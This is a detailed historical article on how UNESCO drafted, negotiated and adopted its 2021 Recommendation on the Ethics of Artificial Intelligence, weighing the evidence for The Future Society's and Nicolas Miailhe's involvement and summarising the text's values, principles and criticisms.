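# The Future Society and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

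## UNESCO's decision to write a global text, and The Future Society before 2020

The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It contains values, principles and policy measures for governments to apply to artificial intelligence (AI), but is not legally binding. An advisory commission studied the question first, a group of 24 experts wrote the draft in 2020, and government negotiators reworked it in 2021. The Future Society (TFS), an AI policy think tank, is connected to the Recommendation mainly through its co-founder Nicolas Miailhe, who had an expert role at UNESCO. When UNESCO decided in late 2019 to write the text, TFS had existed for five years and had run a large public consultation on how to govern AI.

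### What a UNESCO recommendation is

UNESCO's highest governing body is the General Conference, which meets in ordinary session every two years and in which each member state has one vote. It sets international rules mainly through conventions and recommendations. A convention is a treaty that the Conference adopts and each state then chooses whether to ratify, taking on its obligations if it does. Under the rules of procedure in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996), the Conference uses a recommendation to set out principles and norms for regulating a question internationally, and it "invites" states to apply them at home, by legislation or otherwise, in keeping with their own constitutions. States do not sign or ratify a recommendation, so they make no promise that other states could hold them to.

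A recommendation carries a lighter obligation than a convention and is also easier to adopt. Under UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), a convention needs two thirds of the members present and voting, while a recommendation needs only a simple majority. If a draft convention wins a majority but not two thirds, the rules allow the Conference to turn it into a draft recommendation.

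Once the Conference has adopted a recommendation, states' duties are procedural. Within a year of the end of the session, each government must put the text before its competent national authorities, as it would with a convention. It must also report to the General Conference on what it has done, and the Conference publishes its comments. In UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a working paper for the drafters, the secretariat expected such reports on AI about every four years and meant to use them to find good practice, gaps and new risks. A government that reports having done very little breaks no rule, and the procedure carries no penalty. The Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments* goes further, saying that states are "politically and morally obliged" to implement recommendations. That may be so, but the force of such an obligation depends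 on how governments, courts and campaigners in each country treat it.

UNESCO could also have chosen a declaration, the form it had used for the human genome in 1997, human genetic data in 2003 and bioethics in 2005. The rules that require states to report do not cover declarations. Several members of the Executive Board, the council of 58 states that prepares the Conference's agenda, wanted more than a statement of principles. They valued a recommendation for its effect on policy and for the exchange of experience that regular reports would bring. The secretariat argued against a treaty on the grounds that a non-binding text would be more flexible and better suited to ethical questions as complicated as those AI raises.

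The rules also prevent the Conference from voting on a recommendation until the ordinary session after the one at which it decides to have one, so a decision in 2019 meant adoption in 2021 at the earliest. A preliminary report, with a first draft if there is one, must reach governments fourteen months before the session opens, and they have about four months to comment. A final report with a revised text follows seven months before the session, and a special committee of government-appointed experts may then negotiate the text. For a session in November 2021, the preliminary report was due around September 2020. This gave the Ad Hoc Expert Group, which UNESCO's Director-General appointed in March 2020 to draft the text, about half a year.

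### From the COMEST study to the vote of November 2019

COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, is a body of independent experts that has advised UNESCO since 1998. It had published a report on the ethics of robotics in 2017 and was looking at the internet of things when, in August 2018, the Director-General asked it for a preliminary study on AI. COMEST added three outside experts to its working group, which finished the study in February 2019. The full text went to the General Conference in a July 2019 dossier, whose Spanish edition is UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo relativo a la ética* (2019).

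The working group reasoned that AI, as a technology for cognitive tasks, directly affects UNESCO's fields of education, science, culture and communication. In education, it saw a need for basic knowledge of AI, critical thinking and ethical training for engineers. In science, it asked how researchers' reliance on AI systems affects explanation and understanding. In culture, it raised the rights and pay of artists, and in communication, the spread of disinformation and the state of journalism. It separately considered peace, gender equality, sustainability and Africa. It wanted African countries' national AI strategies to take account of local cultures, values and knowledge. The group called its work an exploration and did not claim it was exhaustive.

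The group argued that a new text was needed because no global instrument covered all the fields concerned, according to UNESCO's later summary, which IAMCR's *Ethics of artificial intelligence* reproduces. The group knew that others had written principles for AI. It listed work by the European Commission, the Council of Europe, the engineers' association IEEE, the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) and, on health, the World Health Organization with the International Telecommunication Union. Each of these was regional, professional, confined to one sector or open to a limited membership. None was a single text that had worldwide membership behind it and also dealt with culture, science and education.

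UNESCO's secretariat argued that a technology which crosses borders needs global solutions, and cited the recent surge of ethical declarations on AI as a reason for a global one. The surge could also count as a reason not to add another. When the Executive Board discussed the study in spring 2019, it warned against duplicating the efforts of others, above all within the United Nations, and asked the Director-General for a report on what other organisations were doing. It still agreed that no internationally accepted ethical framework covered all applications of AI, and concluded that a recommendation was timely.

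The Board's record also shows that governments asked for enough in-person negotiating meetings at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, and for African countries and experts from developing countries to take part. They also wanted gender equality to be a priority. Developing countries worried that AI would widen existing gaps in technology and connectivity. The draft resolution that went to the Conference addressed this worry at the start, calling for technology transfer, training and access to data.

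In November 2019 the General Conference adopted the decision as 40 C/Resolution 37. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) quotes the Conference as finding it "timely and relevant" for UNESCO to write a text that would set international standards for the ethics of AI. The Director-General was to submit the text to the next session, in 2021. The resolution set the legal form, subject and deadline, and left the drafters and then governments to decide the content of the principles.

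### The Future Society from 2014 to 2019

TFS began in 2014 at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of government, with Miailhe as one of its founders. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society lists it under its early name, "The Future Society at HKS". According to a biography from the Tufts Institute for Global Leadership, Miailhe co-founded the AI Initiative, a programme on the rise of AI, within TFS in 2015. TFS became an independent non-profit under American law. On Idealist, a listings site for non-profits, it said that it researched the effects and governance of new technologies, advised on how to gain from AI while limiting its harms, and held meetings between governments, companies, international organisations and civil groups.

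The Future Society's largest project in these years was an online consultation, the Global Civic Debate. Foresight for Development's *Governing the rise of Artificial Intelligence* gives its dates as 7 September 2017 to 31 March 2018 and lists a theme on "Rights, Ethics & Bias", which included the question of how designers could build ethical principles into machines whose workings people cannot see. The Future Society published the results in September 2018. Its summary, *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), reports 2,200 participants, 702 writers, 21 online and offline events and more than 3,300 contributions in five languages.

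Those figures come from TFS, the organiser. It also reported 1,291 written proposals and 2,074 votes. These add up to 3,365, so the "contributions" were probably proposals and votes counted together, and about six in ten were votes. The five languages were English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Russian, so there was no Spanish or Arabic edition. TFS described the debate as reaching from China to the United States, Europe and Russia. UNESCO was not one of the 17 partners, which included IEEE, the French data protection authority CNIL, the Tencent Research Institute in China and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The debate did not represent the world's population, and it had the least reach in the regions whose involvement in the AI text mattered so much to UNESCO's Executive Board.

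TFS drew seven "insights" from the debate. The first was that the common notion of AI had become obsolete, and TFS proposed a working definition of AI as large socio-technical systems that run on machine learning, big data and supercomputing. A few months later, COMEST's working group noted that no agreed definition existed. Other insights concerned how AI could help development, people's fear of losing control over important decisions, and the unsettling effect of intelligent machines on human identity. TFS devoted another insight to blockchain (shared digital ledgers), a priority that has dated badly. It suggested that blockchain might help secure data and govern AI, but admitted that most such uses were at an early stage and unexplored.

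The TFS insight closest to UNESCO's later task was that expectations of AI would differ within and between societies, and that no foundational moral or social norms supported a universal view of a future with AI. TFS thought people did share a wish to be able to trust the technology, and it suggested public forums, technical standards, certification and more work on explaining AI decisions as ways to earn that trust. UNESCO's secretariat was more confident about universal values. It wanted an instrument that would help build them into AI systems, and it took internationally agreed human rights as their basis. The two positions are partly compatible, since TFS also wanted policymakers to separate what could remain specific to a culture from what had to be universal. But TFS had not specified which was which, and UNESCO would have to do so in a text for its whole membership.

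The debate's message on governance was that rules should adapt as the technology changed and should stop companies or countries from racing to the "ethical bottom" for market share. Its first recommendation was more about how to make policy than about ethics. It was to build "decision intelligence" into government, meaning a tested understanding of how particular actions lead to particular outcomes.

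TFS also organised the Global Governance of AI Roundtable in 2018 and 2019 at the World Government Summit, a yearly meeting of officials and business leaders in Dubai. Its other conference series, the Athens Roundtable, deals with AI and the rule of law. By the end of 2019, TFS was mainly an organiser of discussions between governments, companies and researchers. Its published work from the civic debate covered many of the subjects that UNESCO would take up, including privacy, inclusion, transparency and human control. Most writing on AI ethics in those years did too, so the overlap is weak evidence that TFS influenced UNESCO.

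### Miailhe and the OECD principles

Miailhe's best-documented work on international principles before 2020 was at the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy market democracies. The OECD lists 55 members of its AI expert group, AIGO, most of whom represented governments or organised interests such as business and trade unions. Miailhe was one of 13 invited experts, alongside staff of DeepMind, OpenAI, MIT and Harvard, and is listed under civil society with the AI Initiative as his affiliation. An event biography, OECD's *Nicolas Miailhe*, credits the group with developing the OECD AI Principles. The member list does not attribute any passage to anyone, so it shows only that Miailhe contributed to the group's work. A later biography, also titled OECD's *Nicolas Miailhe*, places him on three committees of the IEEE initiative on ethically aligned design, one of the efforts that COMEST's working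 group had noted.

The OECD AI Principles date from May 2019 and are also a non-binding recommendation. They consist of five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency; robustness and safety; and accountability. The recommendations cover topics such as research funding, skills and international cooperation.

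UNESCO started its own text six months later. It had 193 member states to the OECD's 36, and its mandate covered culture, education, the sciences and communication as well as the economy. The absence of the United States weakened UNESCO's claim to universality. The country had left at the end of 2018 and so had no vote on the 2019 decision, whereas three American officials sat in the OECD's group.

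Like Miailhe, Moez Chakchouk, then UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information, was one of the OECD's invited experts, so the two men had belonged to the same drafting circle before UNESCO chose its own experts. UNESCO staff could plausibly have come to know Miailhe's work this way, but the overlap does not establish why UNESCO later called on him, or for what.

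## The drafting of 2020 and what is known of Miailhe's part

On 11 March 2020, UNESCO (2020) announced that its Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, had given 24 experts, the Ad Hoc Expert Group, the task of drafting recommendations on AI ethics that countries everywhere could apply. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), Azoulay drew these independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions for geographical balance. Their appointment ran for 24 months, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*, but they drafted the text between late March and early September 2020. It is uncertain whether Miailhe was a member. The sources that mention a UNESCO role for him are short biographies, and their wording better fits a later UNESCO group.

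### Six weeks of drafting online

The group elected Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria and a member of COMEST, as its chair. According to UNESCO's account of the process, which IAMCR reproduces, Sang Wook Yi was rapporteur and the vice-chairs were Constanza Gomez Mont, Irena Nesterova, Golestan (Sally) Radwan and Peter-Paul Verbeek. Ruttkamp-Bloem, Radwan and Verbeek also coordinated working groups, as did Robert Kroplewski, Julie Owono Assevini and Yi Zeng. In the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, the official who led UNESCO's work on AI ethics later credited Ruttkamp-Bloem with leading the drafting. Miailhe held none of these posts.

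Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the experts worked online, over six weeks. On 10 April UNESCO's secretariat gave them a working document that Japan had paid for. The experts were free to decide the content and structure of the text, but UNESCO suggested three "foundational values" (human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment) from which narrower principles would follow. It also attached a skeleton text with blank spaces for ten principles and five policy actions. The secretariat wanted to give the environment the same rank as human rights because earlier sets of AI principles had mostly neglected it, while the main AI methods were using more and more data and energy.

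The secretariat expected the experts to find it easier to list principles than to make them work. Existing guidelines used many of the same headings with different meanings, and left open what to do when two principles conflicted. For example, a developer may need more data about people to correct a biased system, which would reduce their privacy. The secretariat therefore pressed for measures that governments could carry out, such as the Ethical Impact Assessment, a procedure for examining the likely effects of a particular AI system. It also wanted public bodies to ask whether AI was appropriate for a task before they chose a method. A bolder suggestion was that organisations could hire ethics officers who could veto projects.

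More than 40 observers from governments, UN bodies and other intergovernmental organisations attended the group's online discussions from 20 to 24 April and sent written comments. The discussions led to UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May.

### The consultation and the September draft

UNESCO put the May 2020 version out for consultation from the end of June to early August. The cover note to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists more than 800 responses to a public online survey, more than 500 participants in regional and subregional online meetings, and about 500 in deliberation workshops that partner organisations ran for citizens and others. UNESCO held the regional and subregional meetings with host countries and institutions in all its regions. It counted more than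 50,000 comments across the whole consultation.

For that last figure, UNESCO probably counted every remark on every passage separately, since survey responses and participants together come to about 1,800, or nearly 28 comments each. The exercise involved no more people than TFS's Global Civic Debate, for which TFS had reported 2,200 participants, but UNESCO's reach was much wider. Its consultations involved experts from 155 countries, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence urges human-centred governance of AI*.

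Other UN bodies commented separately. On 29 July, 37 UN entities attended an online meeting about the draft, according to India Education Diary's *UN System wide consultation on Ethics of AI*. They also sent the experts a joint text. UNESCO led the writing team, which included the UN's labour, migration, children's and human rights bodies, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group on the Ethics*. UNESCO thus helped write the UN's comments and also provided the staff who supported the drafters.

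The experts began to review the feedback in mid-August and met online from 31 August to 4 September to revise the text. More than 100 observers registered from 43 member states, the UN and other intergovernmental bodies, and this time also from non-governmental organisations. The group completed the revised draft on 7 September 2020. The 24 experts had only three weeks to absorb 50,000 comments, so the secretariat presumably sorted them first. The cover note contains no explanation of how the group chose between conflicting comments. UNESCO then sent the draft to governments, 48 of which commented in writing before the 2021 negotiation.

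### What changed between May and September

A comparison of the two texts shows what the group altered after hearing from outsiders, though not whose comment prompted which change.

The clearest change concerns the law. In May the experts wrote that shared ethical standards could help countries apply existing international law responsibly, on condition that doing so agreed with ethical frameworks and caused no local harm. A government could have read this as permission to put its own ethics above its legal obligations. In the September draft, the experts removed the condition and described the whole instrument as "based on international law". They also added three human rights treaties to the preamble: the 1965 convention against racial discrimination and the 1966 covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights. These treaties bind the states that have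 ratified them, whatever those states do about a UNESCO recommendation. The UN human rights office helped write the joint UN text, so it may have asked for this change, but the timing is the only evidence.

The group also widened the range of people and activities covered. In the May draft, the life cycle of an AI system ran from research to use, with maintenance and disassembly counted as part of use. The September draft adds trade, financing, validation, monitoring and evaluation. It defines an "AI actor" as anyone involved in at least one stage, so an investor who only finances a system would qualify. It also treats states as AI actors as well as rule-makers, so a ministry that uses AI to process benefit claims would be subject to the same ethical guidance as a company.

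The group also expanded the text on refusing technology. The May version protected individuals who did not want to use AI and stated that no one should be left behind "who does not want to" be. In September the group kept a reference to people who do not wish to take part in every technological development, and offered whole societies "a basis to accept or reject AI technologies". That gives a government some support if it decides against a system altogether, although the phrase appears in the opening description of the framework and sets no test for when to refuse.

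Smaller edits changed the tone. In May the group listed human dignity, human rights, leaving no one behind, living in harmony, trustworthiness and the environment as separate values. The September draft has four values, according to the commentary *UNESCO’s First Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*. In May the group also warned that AI might in the long term challenge humans' special sense of "experience and consciousness", but added that "this is not yet the case". It later replaced "consciousness" with "agency" and dropped the reassurance. Both drafts describe poorer countries as underrepresented in the debate on AI ethics, but in September the group added that these countries "have their own capacity". That was closer to what developing countries had wanted, which was a part in writing the rules as well as help in following them.

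### Miailhe's UNESCO expert role

UNESCO's account of the drafting names nine of the 24 experts, all of them officers or working-group coordinators. India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel focusing on Ethics* adds Gill, who had run the secretariat of the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* adds Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a Saudi computer scientist. Miailhe is not among these 11, but no complete list has been found, and he could have held one of the other 13 places.

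The sources that give Miailhe a UNESCO role are both biographies. The Future Society's biography of him, written after he stepped down as its chief executive in December 2023, describes him as an "invited expert" to "UNESCO's High Level Expert Group on AI Ethics". An undated first-person biography on the AI Commons website lists him as an "appointed expert" to the same group. Neither biography dates the role or describes what he did.

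The group's name suggests that it was not the one that drafted the Recommendation. UNESCO used the name High-Level Expert Group for the experts who advised on implementing the Recommendation after its adoption. TFS's biography also suggests this, because it describes Miailhe's role in the present tense at the end of 2023 or later, whereas the drafters' 24 months had ended by the spring of 2022.

Neither clue is conclusive, because people write such biographies loosely and reuse them for years. The European Commission had its own High-Level Expert Group on AI, so the phrase was widely used, and a writer could easily have attached it to the wrong UNESCO body. Headline writers called the drafters simply an "expert group" or a "panel". Al-Abdulkarim's UN biography, by contrast, gives the Ad Hoc Expert Group's exact name and describes its task.

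Miailhe's biographies seem to use "appointed" and "invited" interchangeably. The AI Commons biography calls him an "appointed expert" to AIGO, the OECD's expert group, while the OECD's own list calls him an "invited expert". "Appointed" therefore may not indicate that he was one of the 24 members the Director-General appointed to UNESCO's drafting group. "Invited" does not rule out membership either, since invited experts were full members of the OECD group.

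A 2021 biography from the Stavros Niarchos Foundation, a philanthropic body that had Miailhe as a speaker, is stronger evidence. It listed his posts at the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative), the OECD and the Global Council on Extended Intelligence, and even his three IEEE committees, but did not mention UNESCO. If he had been one of the 24, his term would still have been running, and a seat on a group writing a global text would have been an odd omission. The omission is not proof, because the list of appointments includes the words "among others". Still, Miailhe seems more likely to have joined UNESCO's work after the drafting, as a member of or adviser to the implementation expert group.

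UNESCO asked the 24 experts to write the text collectively, and the published drafts do not attribute sections to individuals. Even if Miailhe was one of them, that would not show that he wrote any particular passage. The 24 also served as independent experts, so a contribution from Miailhe would not automatically have been one from TFS.

### Other routes open to The Future Society

TFS could have contributed without having a member in the group. It could not have observed the April discussions in its own right, because the observers came from governments and intergovernmental bodies, but non-governmental organisations could register for the meeting that began on 31 August. During the summer it could also have answered the public survey, joined a regional meeting or helped to run a workshop, which the Global Civic Debate had prepared it well to do. UNESCO's summaries of these events give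 totals but don't name participants, so they don't show whether TFS took part. No submission or announcement from TFS has been found.

A long annex to the secretariat's working document lists sources for the experts to consider. It includes policy papers from 27 countries, principles from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Samsung, and the Asilomar AI Principles of the Future of Life Institute, one of TFS's partners in the civic debate. It does not include TFS's own report on that debate. The preambles of both drafts list work on AI ethics by companies, professional bodies and non-governmental organisations, but do not mention TFS. Between May and September, the experts added only one name to that passage, the Toronto Declaration on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning.

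The best-documented link between Miailhe and the drafting is indirect, through the OECD. To help the experts, UNESCO's secretariat compiled tables of possible principles and policy actions from existing texts. It copied in all five OECD principles and all five OECD recommendations to governments. Its list of sources also included the OECD's report on AIGO's deliberations and *Ethically Aligned Design*, which was produced by an IEEE initiative on whose committees Miailhe sat. The drafters therefore had material from projects he had worked on, whether or not he was in the group himself. His share in it was small because he was one of 55 members of AIGO, and the secretariat set the OECD's wording beside extracts from more than a dozen other documents.

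## The negotiation of 2021 and the text adopted

Governments had until 31 December 2020 to comment on the September 2020 draft. The 48 member states and two observers commented. UNESCO's secretariat, not the 24 experts, then spent January and February 2021 incorporating the comments. According to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021), member states received the revised draft in March. The special committee of government-appointed experts then took control of the draft.

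### How the special committee worked

Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait chaired the committee, which met online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June 2021. UNESCO's rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, recorded about 300 participants from 102 member states, just over half the membership, and 49 observers. The United States, no longer a member, attended as an observer.

Delegates got through only a very small part of the text in the April session. To speed things up, they agreed to discuss only amendments that mattered greatly to a country, concerned the substance, kept the text effective and did not reopen points already debated. They also arranged consultations between the two sessions. Over 12 days and more than 40 hours, 130 experts from 70 countries went through more than 300 amendments to paragraphs 26 to 134, spending about eight minutes on each on average, although a few difficult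 paragraphs took hours. The experts could only make proposals, but in June the committee approved most of the paragraphs they proposed.

### Where governments disagreed

Several governments feared that readers would take ethics as a replacement for human rights law. In the September 2020 draft, the Ad Hoc Expert Group had written that ethical values could "powerfully shape" laws and offer guidance where legal norms were unclear or missing. The rights group Global Partners Digital (GPD) shared the governments' fear. Its *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), published in April, argued that a separate ethical framework would make human rights law look inadequate and give some governments a way to avoid their obligations. The group's chair assured delegates that the experts did not intend to replace law. Delegates still insisted on placing human rights law clearly above ethical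 values, and in the agreed preamble ethical values only "help develop" policies and laws. After the June session, GPD published a second article under the same title, which found the final text more clearly grounded in human rights law.

Most of the objections that the rapporteur attributed to specific countries came from Iran and Russia. Both wanted to delete a reference to the "precedence" of human rights from a paragraph that also requires consideration for local customs and religious traditions. Russia also wanted to delete the reference to customs and traditions. The other delegates saw the paragraph as a delicate compromise and kept both references. Iran asked for protection against "unilateral coercive measures", a diplomatic term for sanctions that a state imposes without UN backing. The majority considered this outside UNESCO's mandate, and Iran obtained only the words "including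 through multilateralism".

Governments also disagreed about what to call a right. The September 2020 draft gave people a right to know when an algorithm was making a decision. Some states wanted to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so in the agreed text people "should be fully informed" instead, though privacy is still called a right. The same paragraph gained a provision that people should be able to obtain the reasons for a decision affecting their rights and put their case to a member of staff who can correct it.

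The list of prohibited grounds of discrimination took both sessions to settle. The September 2020 draft included sexual orientation and gender identity. The final list omits both, but adds race, colour and descent and ends with "any other grounds". Anyone applying the Recommendation to discrimination against gay or transgender people must rely on that phrase.

Russia also proposed stating that countries would apply the text "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought the text's legal form made this obvious, but accepted the addition. The majority then cited the text's voluntary status when arguing against weakening it elsewhere. For example, when Russia and Iran wanted to tie open data to domestic legislation, other delegates replied that a non-binding text already left national law intact.

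The preambles of both 2020 drafts named two projects in which Miailhe had taken part, the OECD's expert group AIGO and the IEEE's work on ethically aligned design. Delegates moved these names to an annex of the rapporteur's report to avoid long lists that would become outdated. The annex also lists the Global Partnership on AI, where Miailhe held a post and which the September 2020 draft had not mentioned. The adopted Recommendation therefore names none of the three.

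UNESCO has published two dates for the adoption. The Recommendation itself is dated 23 November 2021. Saudi Gazette's *UNESCO member states adopt first global agreement on AI ethics* (2021) also places the vote on that Tuesday, two days before Azoulay presented the text to the public. The UNESCO page that IAMCR reproduces gives 24 November, the last day of the session. The date in the legal text is more authoritative. The General Conference had little left to change. From the preamble to the provisions on data, the adopted text differs from UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 25 June, only in copy-editing.

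### What the Recommendation contains

The published edition of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has 141 numbered paragraphs. It gives no fixed definition of AI, on the grounds that any definition would need to change with the technology. It describes AI systems as systems that can process data and information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, which typically includes reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. The description covers machine learning and "machine reasoning", such as scheduling, search and optimisation. A program that plans hospital rosters by fixed rules might therefore qualify, although the same paragraph refers to a capacity to learn.

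The text has three layers. Its four values are human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles turn these values into more specific standards:

- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight and determination
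- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- awareness and literacy
- multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance

The third layer consists of measures for governments in eleven policy areas: impact assessment, governance, data, international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health. The September 2020 draft had ten. The secretariat made communication and information, one of UNESCO's own fields, a separate area when it revised the draft in early 2021. Its provisions include telling users why a platform has removed their content and letting them appeal.

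The principles can conflict, as the secretariat had warned the experts in 2020. The September 2020 draft referred to "inevitable trade-offs". The final text refers instead to "tensions", which people must resolve case by case. It adds a requirement that any limit on human rights have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. For example, a government that wants data on people's ethnicity to correct a biased system would need a law that permits the collection, and could collect only what the correction requires.

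Some of the measures are quite specific. Under the Recommendation, governments should set aside public money for programmes that support women and girls, and ensure that humans take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. They should not use AI where the harm to the environment would be disproportionate. Users should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a machine and ask for a human instead. Companies from countries with ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when they export to countries without them. But almost every provision uses "should", and none sets a deadline or a sum of money.

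### Surveillance, life-and-death decisions and legal personality

The Recommendation's best-known sentence is that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring usually means rating people by their behaviour and treating them accordingly. Delegates probably added the sentence in May or June 2021. It is not in the September 2020 draft, GPD did not mention it in April but welcomed it as an addition after June, and the consultations between the sessions covered its paragraph.

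The sentence allows no exceptions, but the text defines neither practice, so a government could argue that its camera network is targeted rather than "mass" surveillance. No policy area contains a measure specifically for carrying out the ban. The nearest provisions concern privacy law and a check that public bodies should make before adopting AI. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for such surveillance. Their governments could accept the sentence without giving up much, because they would decide for themselves what it covered.

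Two provisions deal with human control over grave decisions. Under the principle of proportionality, humans should have the final say where a decision may involve life and death or may be irreversible or hard to reverse. The September 2020 draft had covered only life-and-death decisions. Under the principle of human oversight, people may choose to rely on AI in limited contexts but keep ultimate responsibility, and "as a rule" should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems. "As a rule" allows exceptions that the proportionality paragraph does not, and the text does not explain how to reconcile the two.

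GPD found the language on oversight too weak. It wanted human control wherever an AI decision could have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights, and in April it had given criminal sentencing as an example. The wider proportionality paragraph partly meets this objection, since time spent in prison cannot be reversed. The paragraph would not clearly cover a wrongly refused benefit that the authorities could pay later, even if a family had gone hungry in the meantime.

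The provision on legal personality changed little. A legal person, such as a company, can hold rights and duties and can be sued. If an AI system had that status, its maker might try to pass liability to a system that owned nothing. UNESCO's May 2020 version already ruled out that status, and the adopted text keeps ultimate responsibility with humans and existing legal entities. The provision had strong support in 2021. Only Japan is on record as expressing doubt, commenting that there was no international consensus and that the question might become relevant later.

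### Impact assessment and monitoring

In May 2020 the experts "encouraged" states to introduce impact assessments. Under the adopted text, states "should" introduce frameworks for them, such as the Ethical Impact Assessment. A city that wants software to detect benefit fraud would first ask whether AI is appropriate, then which method to use, and then whether using it would violate human rights. If it would, the city should prohibit the use, a step missing from the September 2020 draft. Otherwise the city would examine the likely effects on poor and vulnerable people, involve citizens, obtain an outside review and monitor the system while it is in use.

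The negotiators strengthened this part in some places and weakened it in others. They agreed that developers should test systems that may endanger human rights before putting them on the market, in real-world conditions if necessary. The September 2020 draft required assessments by public authorities to be open to the public. The final text extends this requirement to all such assessments, but only "where appropriate", so an authority could withhold an unfavourable one.

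UNESCO committed to developing both a method for these assessments and the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a questionnaire for judging how prepared a country is to apply the text. Russia wanted them to be available only on request. Other delegates replied that the paragraph already referred to "interested" states, so UNESCO could not impose either on an unwilling government.

States are to monitor their own policies "credibly and transparently", and may consider setting up an ethics commission or an AI observatory. The experts had earlier proposed putting more pressure on those who lagged behind. The May 2020 version included a "compliance meter" for developers, which the experts replaced in September with a self-assessment guide. UNESCO's September 2020 draft proposed publishing a "comparative index" of AI ethics policies, which would have let outsiders compare countries, but the index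 is absent from the final text. Russia still thought the section on evaluation was too long and premature.

### The provision on courts through four texts

The May 2020 version contains nothing on judges or courts except a passing mention of criminal justice among the fields in which algorithms should be fair. The September 2020 draft adds a one-sentence paragraph recommending that states strengthen the judiciary's capacity to make decisions related to AI in line with the rule of law and international standards. The sentence covers judges who rule on disputes about AI and judges who use AI in their deliberations, and it requires human oversight.

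By 25 June 2021, the paragraph had a second sentence about courts' own use of AI. Under it, courts need sufficient safeguards for human rights, the rule of law, judicial independence and human oversight, and their use of AI must serve the public interest. The wording is the same in the final text of November.

The earliest text had no such provision, a later one provided for training, and the final text set conditions on use. Judicial independence is the most important addition. A justice ministry that bought software to suggest criminal sentences could influence judges through the software's design without giving them an order. It could do so even if judges had the final say over every sentence, as human oversight requires. The rapporteur recorded no dispute over the paragraph and did not name a proposer. The paragraph's second sentence could have come from the secretariat's revision in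 early 2021 or from the negotiation itself.

TFS had an obvious interest in such a provision, since its Athens Roundtable deals with AI and the rule of law. But this match is evidence of influence only if the provision would have been less likely without TFS, and many others, including the UN human rights office, had reason to raise the subject. The provision's first sentence appeared after the wide consultation of summer 2020, and its second when the secretariat and governments controlled the text. Observers could speak in the committee, as an association of university teachers did, but the rapporteur named only a few, and TFS was not one of them.

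TFS's distinctive ideas, which are a better test of its influence than shared subjects, do not appear in the Recommendation. The text contains nothing on blockchain or "decision intelligence", both of which TFS had promoted after its civic debate. TFS had also defined AI as large socio-technical systems, meaning technology together with the people and institutions around it. Delegates debated in April whether the text concerned technological or "socio-technological" systems, and settled in June on "AI systems". Showing that TFS caused a particular wording would require evidence such as a dated submission with an unusual phrase that appeared in the next draft, or testimony from a participant.

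### Criticisms and replies

The most common complaint about the Recommendation is that it is not binding. Governments also dropped the September 2020 draft's call for an international legal framework on AI cooperation, which was one route to something stronger. GPD criticised the draft but argued in April 2021 that a voluntary text could still matter, because many states would look to such texts for guidance in the absence of a global treaty on AI, and because a UN agency open to all countries had a legitimacy that European bodies lacked. A voluntary text also had an advantage in the negotiation, where delegates accepted firmer language because it did not bind them. Both arguments hold for governments that want guidance, but a voluntary text can do little to influence those that don't.

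GPD also objected to the breadth of the April draft, which had roughly 100 detailed recommendations in no order of priority. It thought that items such as encouraging museums to use AI obscured the advice on impact assessment and human oversight. The negotiators did not shorten the text, which had 141 paragraphs both before and after the negotiation. *Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (Feinholz, 2021), a presentation by the head of UNESCO's bioethics section, listed the emphasis on how to apply the principles among the draft's distinctive strengths. Detail helps a ministry that already knows what it wants to do. GPD's objection still applies to a government with few staff, because the Readiness Assessment Methodology can reveal gaps but the text does not rank them.

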